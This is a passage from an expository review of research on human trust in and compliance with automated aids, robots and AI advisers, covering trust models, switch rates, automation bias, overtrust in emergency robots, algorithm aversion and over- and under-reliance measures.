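Some models calculate the probability of acceptance directly from the level of trust, t, without separate emission probabilities. In the simplest rule, P(accept) = t, so a person with a trust level of 0.8 accepts 80% of recommendations. This rule does not account for a person who distrusts the aid but would have chosen the same option anyway.

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, add that possibility in a search task much like the one with armour. They describe acceptance as directly proportional to trust, but their formula is

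P(accept) = t + (1 − t) × p

Here p is the probability that the person would choose the recommended option on their own. With t = 0.6 and p = 0.5, the person accepts 80% of recommendations. Acceptance never falls below t, and if trust is zero, the person still accepts some recommendations unless p is also zero.

The formula shows how much an estimate of trust depends on p. Rearranged, it becomes

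t = (acceptance rate − p) / (1 − p)

When a person accepts 80% of recommendations, the estimate of their trust depends on how many of the recommended options they would have chosen anyway. Trust is 0.8 if they would have chosen none of them, 0.6 if they would have chosen half, and zero if they would have chosen 80%.

In this model, rejections are better evidence about trust than acceptances. The probability of a rejection is (1 − t) × (1 − p), so a rejection is six times as likely at t = 0.4 as at t = 0.9 for any p below 1. An acceptance is 2.25 times as likely at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.4 when p is 0, but equally likely at both values of t when p is 1.

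Bhat and colleagues mainly use the formula to estimate how much a person values safety over speed, rather than to estimate trust. Their robot learns these values from the person's choices and estimates trust with the beta trust model. In an experiment with people, adapting to these values benefited trust when the robot started without a good estimate of them. The experiment supports adapting to people's values, but it did not test whether people accept recommendations as the formula predicts.

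A person's confidence in their own answer should also affect p. In *A new model for calculating human trust behavior during human-AI collaboration*, Ding, Pan and colleagues predict acceptance from a person's confidence in themselves and their confidence in the AI. In their model, both fall as a task seems harder, and people revise their confidence in the AI after each outcome using a version of the delta rule. The model predicted the choices of 21 participants with an average accuracy of 97.6%. The researchers tested the model against the data used to fit it, so its accuracy for new people could be lower.

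### A robot that asks for help

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, compared their estimates with trust ratings. Participants supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves. It succeeded 97% of the time in easy trials, where nothing blocked its path, and 75% of the time in hard trials, where there were obstacles. Participants could let the robot try or take over before it tried. Sometimes the robot asked them to collect the object instead.

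The researchers fitted a two-state model to data from 33 students who each completed 71 trials. In this model, unlike the armour model, behaviour depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on trust. In hard trials, people let the robot try 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% when it was low. In easy trials, they nearly always let it try. The table applies the fitted probabilities to a person with a 60% chance of high trust.

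| Emission probabilities from | Estimate after the person follows | Estimate after the person rejects or takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 78% | 11% |
| Akash and colleagues | 99.8% | 3% |
| Mangalindan and colleagues, hard trials | 77% | 14% |
| Mangalindan and colleagues, easy trials | 61% | close to 0% |

Letting the robot try an easy task thus reveals almost nothing about trust, because people would do so in either state.

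After each shelf, participants rated their trust from 0 to 10. The median estimated chance of high trust rose with these ratings, but the estimates varied widely at middling ratings, and nobody gave a rating below 3. Mangalindan and colleagues conclude that the hidden state is "isomorphic" to reported trust, which overstates the match they found.

Compliance may also contribute little to the agreement between the estimates and people's ratings. The researchers' update formula changes the estimate according to the robot's action, the difficulty of the task and the outcome. It counts a takeover as a bad outcome but does not apply the emission probabilities. A takeover in a hard trial therefore lowers an estimate of 60% to 45%, just as a failure by the robot would. A full filtering step, which applies those probabilities, would lower it to about 20%. The agreement with ratings therefore partly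 shows that people report more trust in a robot that has been doing well.

### When the aid acts on its estimate

Once an aid changes its behaviour in response to a trust estimate, the behaviour and the estimate affect each other. The aid observes a person's choice, updates its estimate and selects an action. That action influences the person's trust and next choice, which then change the estimate.

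The help-seeking robot never asked for help in easy trials, and asked in hard trials only when its estimated probability of high trust was below about 73%. This threshold follows from the scoring, in which a success by the robot earned 3 points, a failure lost 4, a takeover by the person earned nothing, and a request for help earned 1. If the person lets the robot try a hard task, it has a 75% chance of success, so the average score is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25. The person lets it try with probability 0.94 when trust is high and 0.43 when trust is low, so not asking for help is worth an average of 0.94 × 1.25 ≈ 1.18 points with high trust and 0.43 × 1.25 ≈ 0.54 with low trust. When the probability of high trust is about 73%, the average across both cases is 1 point, the same as asking for help.

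Eighteen new participants worked with this robot and with one that never asked for help, for 40 trials each. The median score was 84 with the trust-based policy and 69 without it. Participants also reported more trust after working with the robot that asked for help, with an average score of 50.7, compared with 44.9 for the other robot.

The difference in scores is larger than the model can explain. By the researchers' figures, the robot that never asked should have averaged about 76 points. If people let the robot try every time, the average would rise only to about 81. Chance may have widened the gap, or people may have been good at taking over just before a failure. The comparison also does not show whether the robot needed a trust estimate, since asking for help in randomly chosen hard trials might have worked too.

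Acting on the estimate can also remove the evidence needed to correct it. When the robot asks for help, people always help, whether they trust it or not, so their behaviour gives no evidence of their trust. The estimate then changes only through the transition probabilities. In the fitted model, each request in a hard trial has a 13% chance of turning low trust into high trust. A robot whose estimate had fallen to 45% would pass the threshold after six requests, even if the person's attitude had not changed. The 13% figure has an uncertainty of 17 percentage points, so the true effect of asking could be zero.

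A related problem affects the armour robot. When its estimate of trust is very high, it may show thermal images, which give people better grounds for rejecting a wrong recommendation. In the model, such a rejection is a sign of low trust, so the robot may then change its display again. Akash and colleagues note that they fitted their model to missions in which transparency stayed the same, so it does not account for these rapid changes.

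The aid also needs a sensible goal. In *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot cleared a table while a person watched and could intervene. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a typical run in which the robot moved plastic bottles first to build trust, and moved a wine glass only once it estimated that the person's trust was high enough. A robot that ignored trust started with the glass, and a person with low initial trust stopped it. The trust-based policy improved team performance in experiments with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot. However, the results suggested that maximising trust for its own sake may not improve performance. If the robot is likely to drop the glass, the team does better when the person trusts it little enough to step in.

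## When is compliance a misleading measure of trust?

Hidden-state models treat a followed recommendation as evidence of trust, but people also follow recommendations for other reasons. The simplest is that they had already reached the same answer.

### Agreement and the switch rate

Suppose a person agrees with an aid in 70% of cases before seeing its recommendation, and their final answer matches it in 85%. Compliance is 85%, but in most of those cases the person had nothing to give up. They first disagreed with the aid in 30 of every 100 cases and came round to its answer in 15 of them, so their switch rate is 50%. If a is the share of cases in which the person agrees at first and s is the switch rate,

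final agreement = a + (1 − a) × s

Someone else with a switch rate of 50% who starts at 50% agreement ends at 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 75%. These two people are equally willing to drop their own answer for the aid's, yet their compliance differs by ten points. (The formula assumes that nobody abandons an answer after the aid confirms it, which almost never happened in the picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues.)

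Studies count only initial disagreements because, when the aid confirms a person's first answer, someone who trusts it completely and someone who ignores it respond identically. Agreement can also cause trust. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may put a lot of trust in a system that agrees with them without having assessed its advice.

A researcher who doesn't record first answers cannot use the formula, because a is unknown. Very different people can then show the same compliance, as in the model of Bhat and colleagues. If final agreement is 85%, the switch rate could be 85% if the person never agreed at first, or zero if they already agreed in 85% of cases.

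Researchers can estimate the average value of a from a group working without the aid. But this doesn't show which answers the aid changed, and the average may be wrong for people who have the aid, since they may look less carefully when they expect help.

Counting only the trials where a person initially disagrees with the aid leaves less data. Someone whose initial answers match the aid's 90% of the time disagrees with it in about four of 40 trials. If that person's true rate of switching to the aid's answer is 50%, the rate observed over four trials would have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

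The switch rate also misses any influence that doesn't lead to a switch. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment in which 440 people received advice that contradicted their judgement and was presented as coming from AI. Their confidence fell, and it fell further among those who rejected the advice, even though a count of switches would record no effect on them. The difference may arise because people who switched ended up with an answer that the AI supported.

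### Other reasons to comply

Even a well-measured switch rate depends on how good people are at the task and how good they think they are. Imagine two people who both know that an aid is right 90% of the time. The first has a d′ of 2, as in the earlier examples, and does best to switch in 73% of disagreements. The second has a d′ of 1 and, working alone, is right in only 69% of cases. When the aid contradicts the second person, it is right 80% of the time, and the best switch rate is 98%. The two should therefore comply at different rates even though they have the same opinion of the aid. An expert who underrates their own ability might switch as often as the second person.

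Checking a recommendation takes effort, and that affects compliance too. Let q be the probability that a recommendation is correct, and suppose that a check always reveals the right answer. Checking is worthwhile when

(1 − q) × cost of an error > cost of checking

Compliance can change while a person's estimate of an aid's reliability stays the same. A clerk who believes that 90% of an aid's recommendations are correct, and who would lose 60 minutes to an undetected error, expects to lose 6 minutes by accepting a recommendation unchecked. If a check takes 5 minutes, the clerk checks everything, rejects the 10% that are wrong and complies 90% of the time. If a check takes 8 minutes, the clerk accepts everything and compliance is 100%. A heavy workload has the same effect as a slower check, because checking takes time from other urgent work. Higher stakes have the opposite effect. If the clerk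 would lose 120 minutes to an undetected error, the expected loss is 12 minutes, and the clerk checks everything even when a check takes 8 minutes.

The evidence on whether higher stakes change how people use advice is mixed. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. When participants gained from accuracy and lost from errors, they sought the advice less often and followed it less. But Roberts, in a master's thesis on investment decisions with 384 participants, found that higher stakes did not change how much weight people gave to an algorithm's advice. An important difference between the tasks is that someone who doubts an answer to a factual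 question can say "I don't know", while an investor still has to settle on an amount.

Instructions can make people comply regardless of their trust in a system. If an airport requires screeners to search every bag that sets off an alarm, compliance will be 100% whatever they think of the detection system. The way an organisation presents advice also affects compliance. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment with one of Germany's largest savings banks, in which customers were more willing to take up AI-based advice when a human adviser was involved. Much of the effect came from the emotional appeal of having a human involved, so customers' compliance was partly a response to the adviser.

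Rejecting a recommendation is as ambiguous as following one. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) distinguishes people who reject algorithms because they think them less able from people who simply dislike choosing them. Someone in the second group could correctly estimate that an algorithm is highly reliable and still reject its advice. In Antoniou's experiment, participants who evaluated answers to economic questions showed neither kind of aversion.

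### One compliance rate, several levels of trust

These causes make it impossible to work backwards from compliance alone. Consider a person who switches for one of two reasons. With probability t, they accept the aid's answer because they trust it. In the remaining cases, they accept it with probability w because they are too busy to work out who is right. Then

switch rate = t + (1 − t) × w

A switch rate of 60% fits all of these people:

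| Accepts because of trust (t) | Otherwise accepts because busy (w) | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 40% | 33% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% | 60% |
| 0% | 60% | 60% |

There is one equation and two unknowns, so trust is what statisticians call *not identified*. Observing the person for another thousand cases would make the 60% estimate more precise, but all four rows would still be consistent with the data.

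A second condition can help. Suppose the same person switches in only 40% of disagreements when work is quiet. If quiet periods remove time pressure entirely, w is zero there and t must be 40%. But if they only halve w, the two equations give t = 20% and w = 50% in busy periods. The second measurement therefore narrows the possibilities only if the researcher assumes something about how quiet periods change w. The researcher must also assume that trust is the same in both periods, which is easier to defend if they assign busy and quiet periods at random.

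Each of the other causes calls for a measurement of its own.

| Possible cause of compliance | What to measure or vary | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior agreement | Record a first answer | High compliance with a low switch rate |
| Low self-confidence | Ask how sure the person is of the first answer | People with equal reliability estimates switch more when less sure |
| Workload | Assign busy and quiet periods at random | The switch rate falls in quiet periods |
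| Cost of checking | Make checks quicker and log them | People check more and accept fewer wrong recommendations |
| Stakes | Vary the penalty for errors | Compliance changes while the reliability estimate stays the same |
| Instructions | Compare compulsory with optional use | Compliance falls when use is optional |

For several of these tests, researchers need to collect a reliability estimate or a trust rating as well as measure behaviour. Without one, a researcher who sees compliance fall after raising the penalty cannot rule out that the penalty made people think worse of the aid.

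### Selective feedback

The person's choices can affect their opinion of the aid as well as reflect it, because in many jobs those choices determine which outcomes the person sees.

A technician receives warnings that a machine is about to fail and can check a warning only by opening the machine. The warnings are correct 70% of the time, and the technician opens the machine as long as they think a warning is at least 50% likely to be correct. They estimate this likelihood by counting correct and false warnings, as in the beta-binomial model, and start with 3 imagined correct warnings and 2 imagined false ones, which gives 60%. If the first two warnings are false, which has a 9% chance, the estimate falls to 3/7, or 43%. The technician then stops opening machines, sees no more outcomes and stays at 43%. Including unlucky runs that come later, the chance that the technician eventually stops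 for good is (0.3 / 0.7)² ≈ 18%. A colleague who starts at 40% never opens a machine. A technician whose estimate is too high keeps opening machines and so corrects it, so the errors that last are estimates that are too low.

The bias is reversed when following the aid hides some of its errors. A lender who follows a recommendation to refuse a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Suppose that, for every 100 applicants, an aid recommends lending to 60, of whom 54 would repay, and refusing 40, of whom 20 would repay. It is right about the 54 who would repay their loans and the 20 it rightly refuses, so its reliability is 74%. A lender who always follows it sees the outcomes of only the 60 loans and finds that it was right 90% of the time, while a lender who lends to everyone sees all 100 outcomes and arrives at 74%.

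The first lender has drawn a reasonable conclusion from the available outcomes, though an observer might call it overtrust. The lender's mistake is assuming that the aid's refusals are as accurate as its approvals. The beta trust model would produce the same estimate for both lenders if a researcher entered the aid's full record instead of the outcomes each lender saw. Laboratory experiments often avoid this problem by revealing the correct answer after every trial, so their results may not apply to work in which nobody reveals the correct answer after each decision.

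### When attitudes and behaviour part

In November 2026, *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* published three experiments by Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, of City St George's, University of London, on investment advice. Antipov (2026) describes the design in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"). The more than 1,250 participants could win or lose real money. They first said whether they would prefer financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose a human. They then studied the investment options and made a provisional decision. The researchers randomly assigned them a human or AI adviser, and after receiving the adviser's recommendation, participants could change the amount they invested.

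A common way to measure influence in such a task is the *weight of advice*:

weight = (final amount − first amount) / (recommended amount − first amount)

A person who plans to invest £40, receives advice to invest £80 and settles on £60 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Like the switch rate, this measure can be used only when the person gives an answer before seeing the advice and the advice differs from that answer.

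In all three experiments, participants took the AI's advice into account about as much as the human's, despite their stated preference. One experiment also measured trust. People who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, but they were no less influenced by the AI's recommendations when they received them.

Musso and Kappes (2023) earlier presented two experiments of this kind, one in which 138 people received advice over 32 rounds of investing and another in which 578 people received it over 26 rounds. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* reports on 716 participants, the sum of those two groups, and also finds no link between preference and the use of advice. The two experiments are probably among the three published ones, so they shouldn't count as a separate replication.

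Despite this result, attitudes may still affect behaviour. Trust predicted which adviser people wanted, but the study assigned advisers at random. Outside the laboratory, someone who distrusts AI may never ask it for advice and so never appear in a compliance record. The trust question also seems to have been about AI in general, and a person can be wary of AI as a technology but still find a particular recommendation sensible. Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that hardly affect how they assess a given piece of advice.

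Findings from other studies of financial advice are only partly consistent. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) gave 1,176 people investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Participants followed the AI's recommendations more often, but preferred the human when they could choose their adviser. This pattern weakened after they saw how the investments turned out. In Roberts's thesis, people gave more weight to advice labelled as human, but only when it recommended investing less than they had planned. Because this preference depended on the direction of the advice, it looks more like caution about money than distrust of a source.

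People can also view an adviser favourably without changing their behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), people decided how much to donate after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. This is weaker evidence of a gap between trust and compliance than it seems, because neither kind of adviser changed donations on average, so there was little influence for trust to explain. How much to give is also partly a question of values, and a person may trust an adviser's facts but ignore its opinion on such questions.

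Trust ratings and decisions may differ partly because people make them in different roles. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who evaluate advice without acting on it, from decision-makers, who must choose whether to follow it. People answering a general trust questionnaire judge as bystanders.

Some researchers and institutions still treat influence as trust. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose the better fund by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive had a smaller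 effect. In its press release, the University of Bayreuth (2026) calls the gap between AI and human advisers a "difference in trust" and cites the amounts participants invested as evidence.

The same experiment shows why inferring trust from compliance is risky. Some participants learned that the chatbot belonged to a bank that could profit from their choice, and it influenced them just as much. Their choices fit several explanations. They may have trusted the chatbot as much as before, or they may have trusted it less but found its arguments persuasive or had no easy way to compare the funds themselves.

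### Modelling behaviour without trust

Drnec and colleagues conclude from this kind of ambiguity that researchers who want to manage how people use automation should concentrate on behaviour. They argue that accidents and wasted effort come from what people do, and that the same level of trust can lead to different behaviour. They cite operators who reported high trust but chose manual control, and others who reported low trust but relied on a poor aid, particularly under a heavy workload. Even with a perfect moment-to-moment measure of trust, a designer therefore could not predict what an operator would do next. Compliance and reliance in Meyer's sense are observable, and researchers can relate them directly to properties of the aid without reference to trust. Drnec and colleagues describe one such result, in which the predictive value of an alarm strongly affected reliance only when that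 value was below 75%.

Their position is less behaviourist than it sounds, because they want to study the decision an operator makes just before acting. A record of behaviour shows a mistake only after the operator has made it. They think the operator decides by weighing risks and rewards, and that trust may be part of this weighing.

The main argument for keeping the concept of trust is that attitudes may help predict behaviour in new situations. In the two-cause example, a person with t = 60% and w = 0 behaves the same as a person with t = 0 and w = 60% while both are busy. A behavioural model fitted in that period predicts that both will have a switch rate of 60% in a quiet week, but the first person would stay at 60% and the second would drop to zero. A valid measure of trust would distinguish them before the quiet week.

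Some evidence suggests that attitudes carry information that compliance does not. In the experiment by Musso and Kappes, trust predicted which adviser people chose, but the weight they gave to assigned advice would not have revealed this choice. In the multi-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who were generally more willing to trust automation began with higher expectations of an unfamiliar AI. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports on Wharton School research that links high trust to adopting AI answers, including wrong ones, without critical thought. None of these studies tests the idea directly. To do so, a researcher would have to record people's compliance with one aid, change the aid or the workload, and see whether trust ratings improve predictions based on the earlier behaviour.

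A defender of the behavioural approach could reply that the model in the two-cause example only lacked a measure of workload. If a model included workload, self-confidence, and the time and effort of checking, and used data from varied conditions, adding trust might explain little more. This is plausible for an airport that logs thousands of decisions by the same screeners. It is less plausible for a new aid, because no one has used it yet and a questionnaire may be the only information about its users.

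### Physiological data

Brain and eye signals might help researchers track trust without interrupting people or relying on their choices. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) tested 30 people with three music recommenders that were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. Before each ten-second excerpt, the recommender predicted whether the listener would like or dislike it. The researchers knew which predictions were right because the listeners had already rated the songs. During the task, participants rated each song from 1 to 9 and, after every tenth song, their trust in the recommender, while the researchers recorded pupil size and electrical activity in the brain (EEG).

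From the first ten songs onwards, participants trusted the 80% accurate recommender most, the 50% one less and the 20% one least. EEG activity in the theta band, a range of slow brain rhythms, was lowest for the 80% system after its prediction appeared, but did not differ significantly between the other two. A device that estimated trust from this signal could identify the most accurate recommender but would miss the difference in trust between the 50% and 20% systems. Pupil size after the prediction appeared did not differ between any of the three.

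The analyses also relate the signals to the recommenders' accuracy, not to each person's trust ratings. Accuracy affects other things besides trust, such as how surprising a song is and how uncertain the listener feels while waiting for it. A signal that responds to surprise or uncertainty would have the same problem as compliance, because one reading could have several causes.

How much people trust a recommender can also differ greatly from how much they use it. Participants gave the 20% recommender the lowest trust ratings of the three, but they seem to have learned to use its information. It made only two kinds of prediction and was wrong 80% of the time, so a listener who reversed its predictions would be right as often as one who followed the 80% system. A learning model fitted to the song ratings suggested that participants came to expect better songs after a "dislike" prediction from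 the 20% recommender.

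## Why do people follow wrong advice and reject right advice?

Researchers often study over-reliance and under-reliance in separate experiments, but both depend on how readily a person accepts an aid's advice when it contradicts their own judgment. A change that reduces one error can therefore easily increase the other.

### The link between the two errors

Take the cases in which a person's first answer differs from the aid's recommendation and one of the two is right. Let s_W be the share of wrong recommendations that the person adopts, and s_R the share of right ones. Then

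over-reliance rate = s_W

under-reliance rate = 1 − s_R

sum of the two rates = 1 − (s_R − s_W)

Someone who adopts 60% of contrary advice, whether or not it is right, has an over-reliance rate of 60% and an under-reliance rate of 40%. If they start adopting 70%, the rates become 70% and 30%. The two rates add up to 100% as long as the person adopts right and wrong advice equally often. Both rates can fall together only if the person gets better at telling right advice from wrong, which widens the gap between the shares of right and wrong advice they adopt (s_R and s_W).

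The total number of errors can still change, because right and wrong advice are not equally common. The person with d′ = 2 from the earlier example disagrees with a 90%-reliable aid in 227 of 1,000 cases. The aid is right in 143 of these and the person in 84.

| What the person does in the 227 disagreements | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 0 | 143 | 143 |
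| Accepts 73% of advice at random | 61 | 39 | 100 |
| Always accepts the advice | 84 | 0 | 84 |
| Uses the best cutoffs | 38 | 16 | 54 |

The person in the last row also accepts 73% of the advice, but mainly when their own evidence is weak. Their over-reliance rate is 45% and their under-reliance rate is 11%, compared with 73% and 27% for someone who accepts the same amount of advice at random.

An experiment in which the aid is always wrong can measure s_W but not s_R. People who accept 80% of the wrong advice might also accept 80% of right advice, which would mean they can't tell the two apart, or they might accept all the right advice. A participant who ignored every recommendation would get a perfect score in such an experiment.

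### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for it in a well-known early study, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). People performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the computer made *errors of omission*, missing events that it failed to flag, and *errors of commission*, following its wrong recommendations even though their training and other, fully accurate instruments contradicted them. People without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

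Much larger experiments have now tested AI advice. Marcoccia and colleagues asked people about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They expected most such details to be missing from online text, so that a language model would invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Each participant answered six questions and could leave any of them blank or write "I don't know". In the first four experiments, participants with access to the AI chose whether to consult it on each question. In the last, its answer appeared automatically.

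The table gives the share of "I don't know" responses in each experiment and the share of correct answers in the three larger ones. Where accuracy affected pay, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Pay depended on accuracy | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
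|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | no | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

All eight changes were falls, the largest from 44% to 3%. The smallest, in Experiment 2, started from only 17%, perhaps because that experiment also asked people how confident they were, which may have encouraged them to guess. When pay did not depend on accuracy, the AI reduced the overall share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%.

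In Experiment 3, some participants must have dropped a correct answer, or never looked for one, because the AI gave them a wrong one. Among participants who were not paid for accuracy, those without the AI answered about 40% of the questions wrong, and those with it answered about 87% wrong. Of the 47-point increase, 30 points correspond to questions that people would otherwise have declined to answer, and 17 to questions they would otherwise have got right.

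Paying people for accuracy helped, but not enough to make up for the bad advice. Under the payment rule in Experiment 3, the average participant would have lost about 3 cents over six questions without the AI and about 36 cents with it. Someone who declined to answer all six would have lost nothing. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but found no significant evidence of this in any of the three experiments that tested it.

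It is less clear whether the participants behaved unreasonably. Under the payment rule, answering is better than declining whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In Experiment 2, when money was at stake, people with the AI rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100, compared with 38 for people without it, so answering made sense to them. Their mistake was being too confident, and even that had some basis in experience, because the more advanced models GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got all but the hardest of the six questions right. A person who can answer 27.5% of the questions correctly does better by copying any AI that answers more of them correctly.

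The experiments show that people accept a lot of wrong advice on questions they can't easily answer themselves. Because every participant with AI access used the same AI, which was almost always wrong, the experiments don't show how well people match their reliance to an AI's reliability. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

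### Following robots into danger

People sometimes follow bad guidance even when they could easily do without it. The Korean journalist 홍 (2026), in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* ("At a robot's word in a fire, three in five ignored the exit and headed into the flames"), describes a virtual-reality experiment with about 300 students at the University of California, Merced. A robot guided each student through a detailed recreation of the researchers' laboratory, took two wrong turns on the way and admitted both mistakes.

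Then a fire or a shooting began. In the fire, a device around the student's neck emitted the smell of smoke and a heater gave off warmth. In the shooting, students heard screams and breaking glass. The robot announced an emergency and told the student to follow it, and 59% of students followed it past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire.

When the robot's power went off, every student immediately fled to safety or hid. They evidently took the danger seriously and could find a safe place without help, so neither indifference nor ignorance explains why most of them followed the robot. Students were also more likely to follow a humanoid robot (69% of the time) than a non-humanoid one (49%). If the two groups were about the same size, this 20-point difference is more than three times what chance would typically produce. Students who generally liked robots were also more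 likely to follow.

The researchers suggest that extreme stress narrows people's attention and strengthens their instinct to stay with others, and that people who see the robot as a well-meaning companion extend this instinct to it. That would explain the effect of the humanoid shape. But some students may have followed because they thought the experimenters expected it, or because they assumed the robot knew where the danger was. The reported results also don't include a robot that made no mistakes, so they don't show how much the tested robot's two mistakes reduced compliance.

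A similar experiment ten years earlier used a real building. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) had 26 people follow a guide robot during an ordinary task, then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it navigate badly a few minutes before. With only 13 people in that group, the true rate could be as low as about 75%. In further exploratory tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

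Robinette's team had not expected this, because people did not follow a faulty robot in their earlier virtual experiments, which put no one in danger. *The Development of Overtrust*, a psychological study of trust in robots, suggests that danger may increase overtrust, perhaps because frightened people are glad to share responsibility. The original comparison could not show whether the danger or the robot's physical presence made the difference. The Merced experiment makes danger the more plausible cause, because most students followed its robot even though it was virtual.

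Earlier work at Merced found that people also defer to robots in tasks that require judgement. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), participants controlled a simulated armed drone and decided, with advice from a robot, whether to fire at targets. The researchers told them that the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong. Its advice was random. According to a news release, UC Merced's *Study*, about two thirds of participants changed their minds when the robot disagreed with them. Random advice carries no information, so if someone who is right 70% of the time alone switches in response to it, they have a 70% chance of abandoning a right answer. If there are two options and they switch in two thirds of disagreements, they would be right only 57% of the time.

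A robot in the room and a virtual one had about the same influence on the drone decisions. The robot more strongly influenced participants who judged it to be more intelligent.

### Algorithm aversion

The best-known evidence that people reject right advice comes from *Algorithm aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). In five experiments, participants watched a statistical algorithm, a person, both or neither make forecasts. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

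Later experiments have not consistently found this. *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing* (Germann and Merkle, 2023) gave participants the same kind of choice, between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm. Participants cared about returns but had no strong preference for either, and they did not lose confidence in the algorithm more quickly after it erred. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

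The results disagree partly because the experiments measured different things. Participants in the 2015 experiments chose a source for all future forecasts, while those in the 2019 experiments mostly adjusted an estimate after seeing advice. Musso and Kappes found that these two responses can differ. Algorithm aversion is therefore better evidence that people sometimes avoid a source than that they reject its advice once they have it.

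### An aid that helped novices but not experts

Professional experience might lead people to dismiss good advice. In the X-ray experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, certified screeners and students searched for guns and knives, half of each group with an aid and half without. The aid was 75% reliable. It always gave an alert when a weapon was present, but it sometimes marked the wrong object or gave a false alarm. Participants knew only that the aid might sometimes fail, and they could turn it off.

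| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners' d′ | 2.29 | 2.33 |
| Students' d′ | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Weapons that screeners marked correctly | 74% | 78% |
| Weapons that students marked correctly | 42% | 57% |

Only the students improved significantly. With 15 people in each group, the evidence that the students benefited more than the screeners is borderline for d′ (p = 0.06) and stronger for marking the weapon (p = 0.009).

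The screeners followed the aid's alarms more often than the students did, so they were not ignoring it. The aid also made both groups more willing to report a weapon. The screeners' threshold c fell from 0.43 to 0.17 with the aid, but their decisions did not become more accurate.

A likelier explanation is that the aid could do little to improve the screeners' accuracy. With the best cutoff, their d′ of 2.29 corresponds to about 87% correct answers, well above the aid's 75%. The students' unaided d′ corresponds to about 72%, slightly below the aid. The aid was most useful when it gave no alarm, because those bags never contained a weapon, but the screeners already passed nearly all of them. The students rejected more of these bags, so by this measure they under-relied on the aid more than the screeners did.

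Three of the 15 screeners with access to the aid kept it off throughout, while all the students used it. This is a clearer case of experts refusing help. Their refusal may also have lowered the screeners' average benefit, because the comparison of d′ included them.

### Two small error rates with different denominators

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in the same people. The study used two tournaments of quizbowl, a competitive trivia game, with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Before each round, teams picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. On the questions relevant here, a team agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, then gave a final answer.

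The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Choosing perfectly between the two AIs' answers would have given the right answer 78% of the time. Gor and colleagues report an under-reliance rate of 3.9% and an over-reliance rate of 1.7%, and conclude that teams are, if anything, too cautious about AI help.

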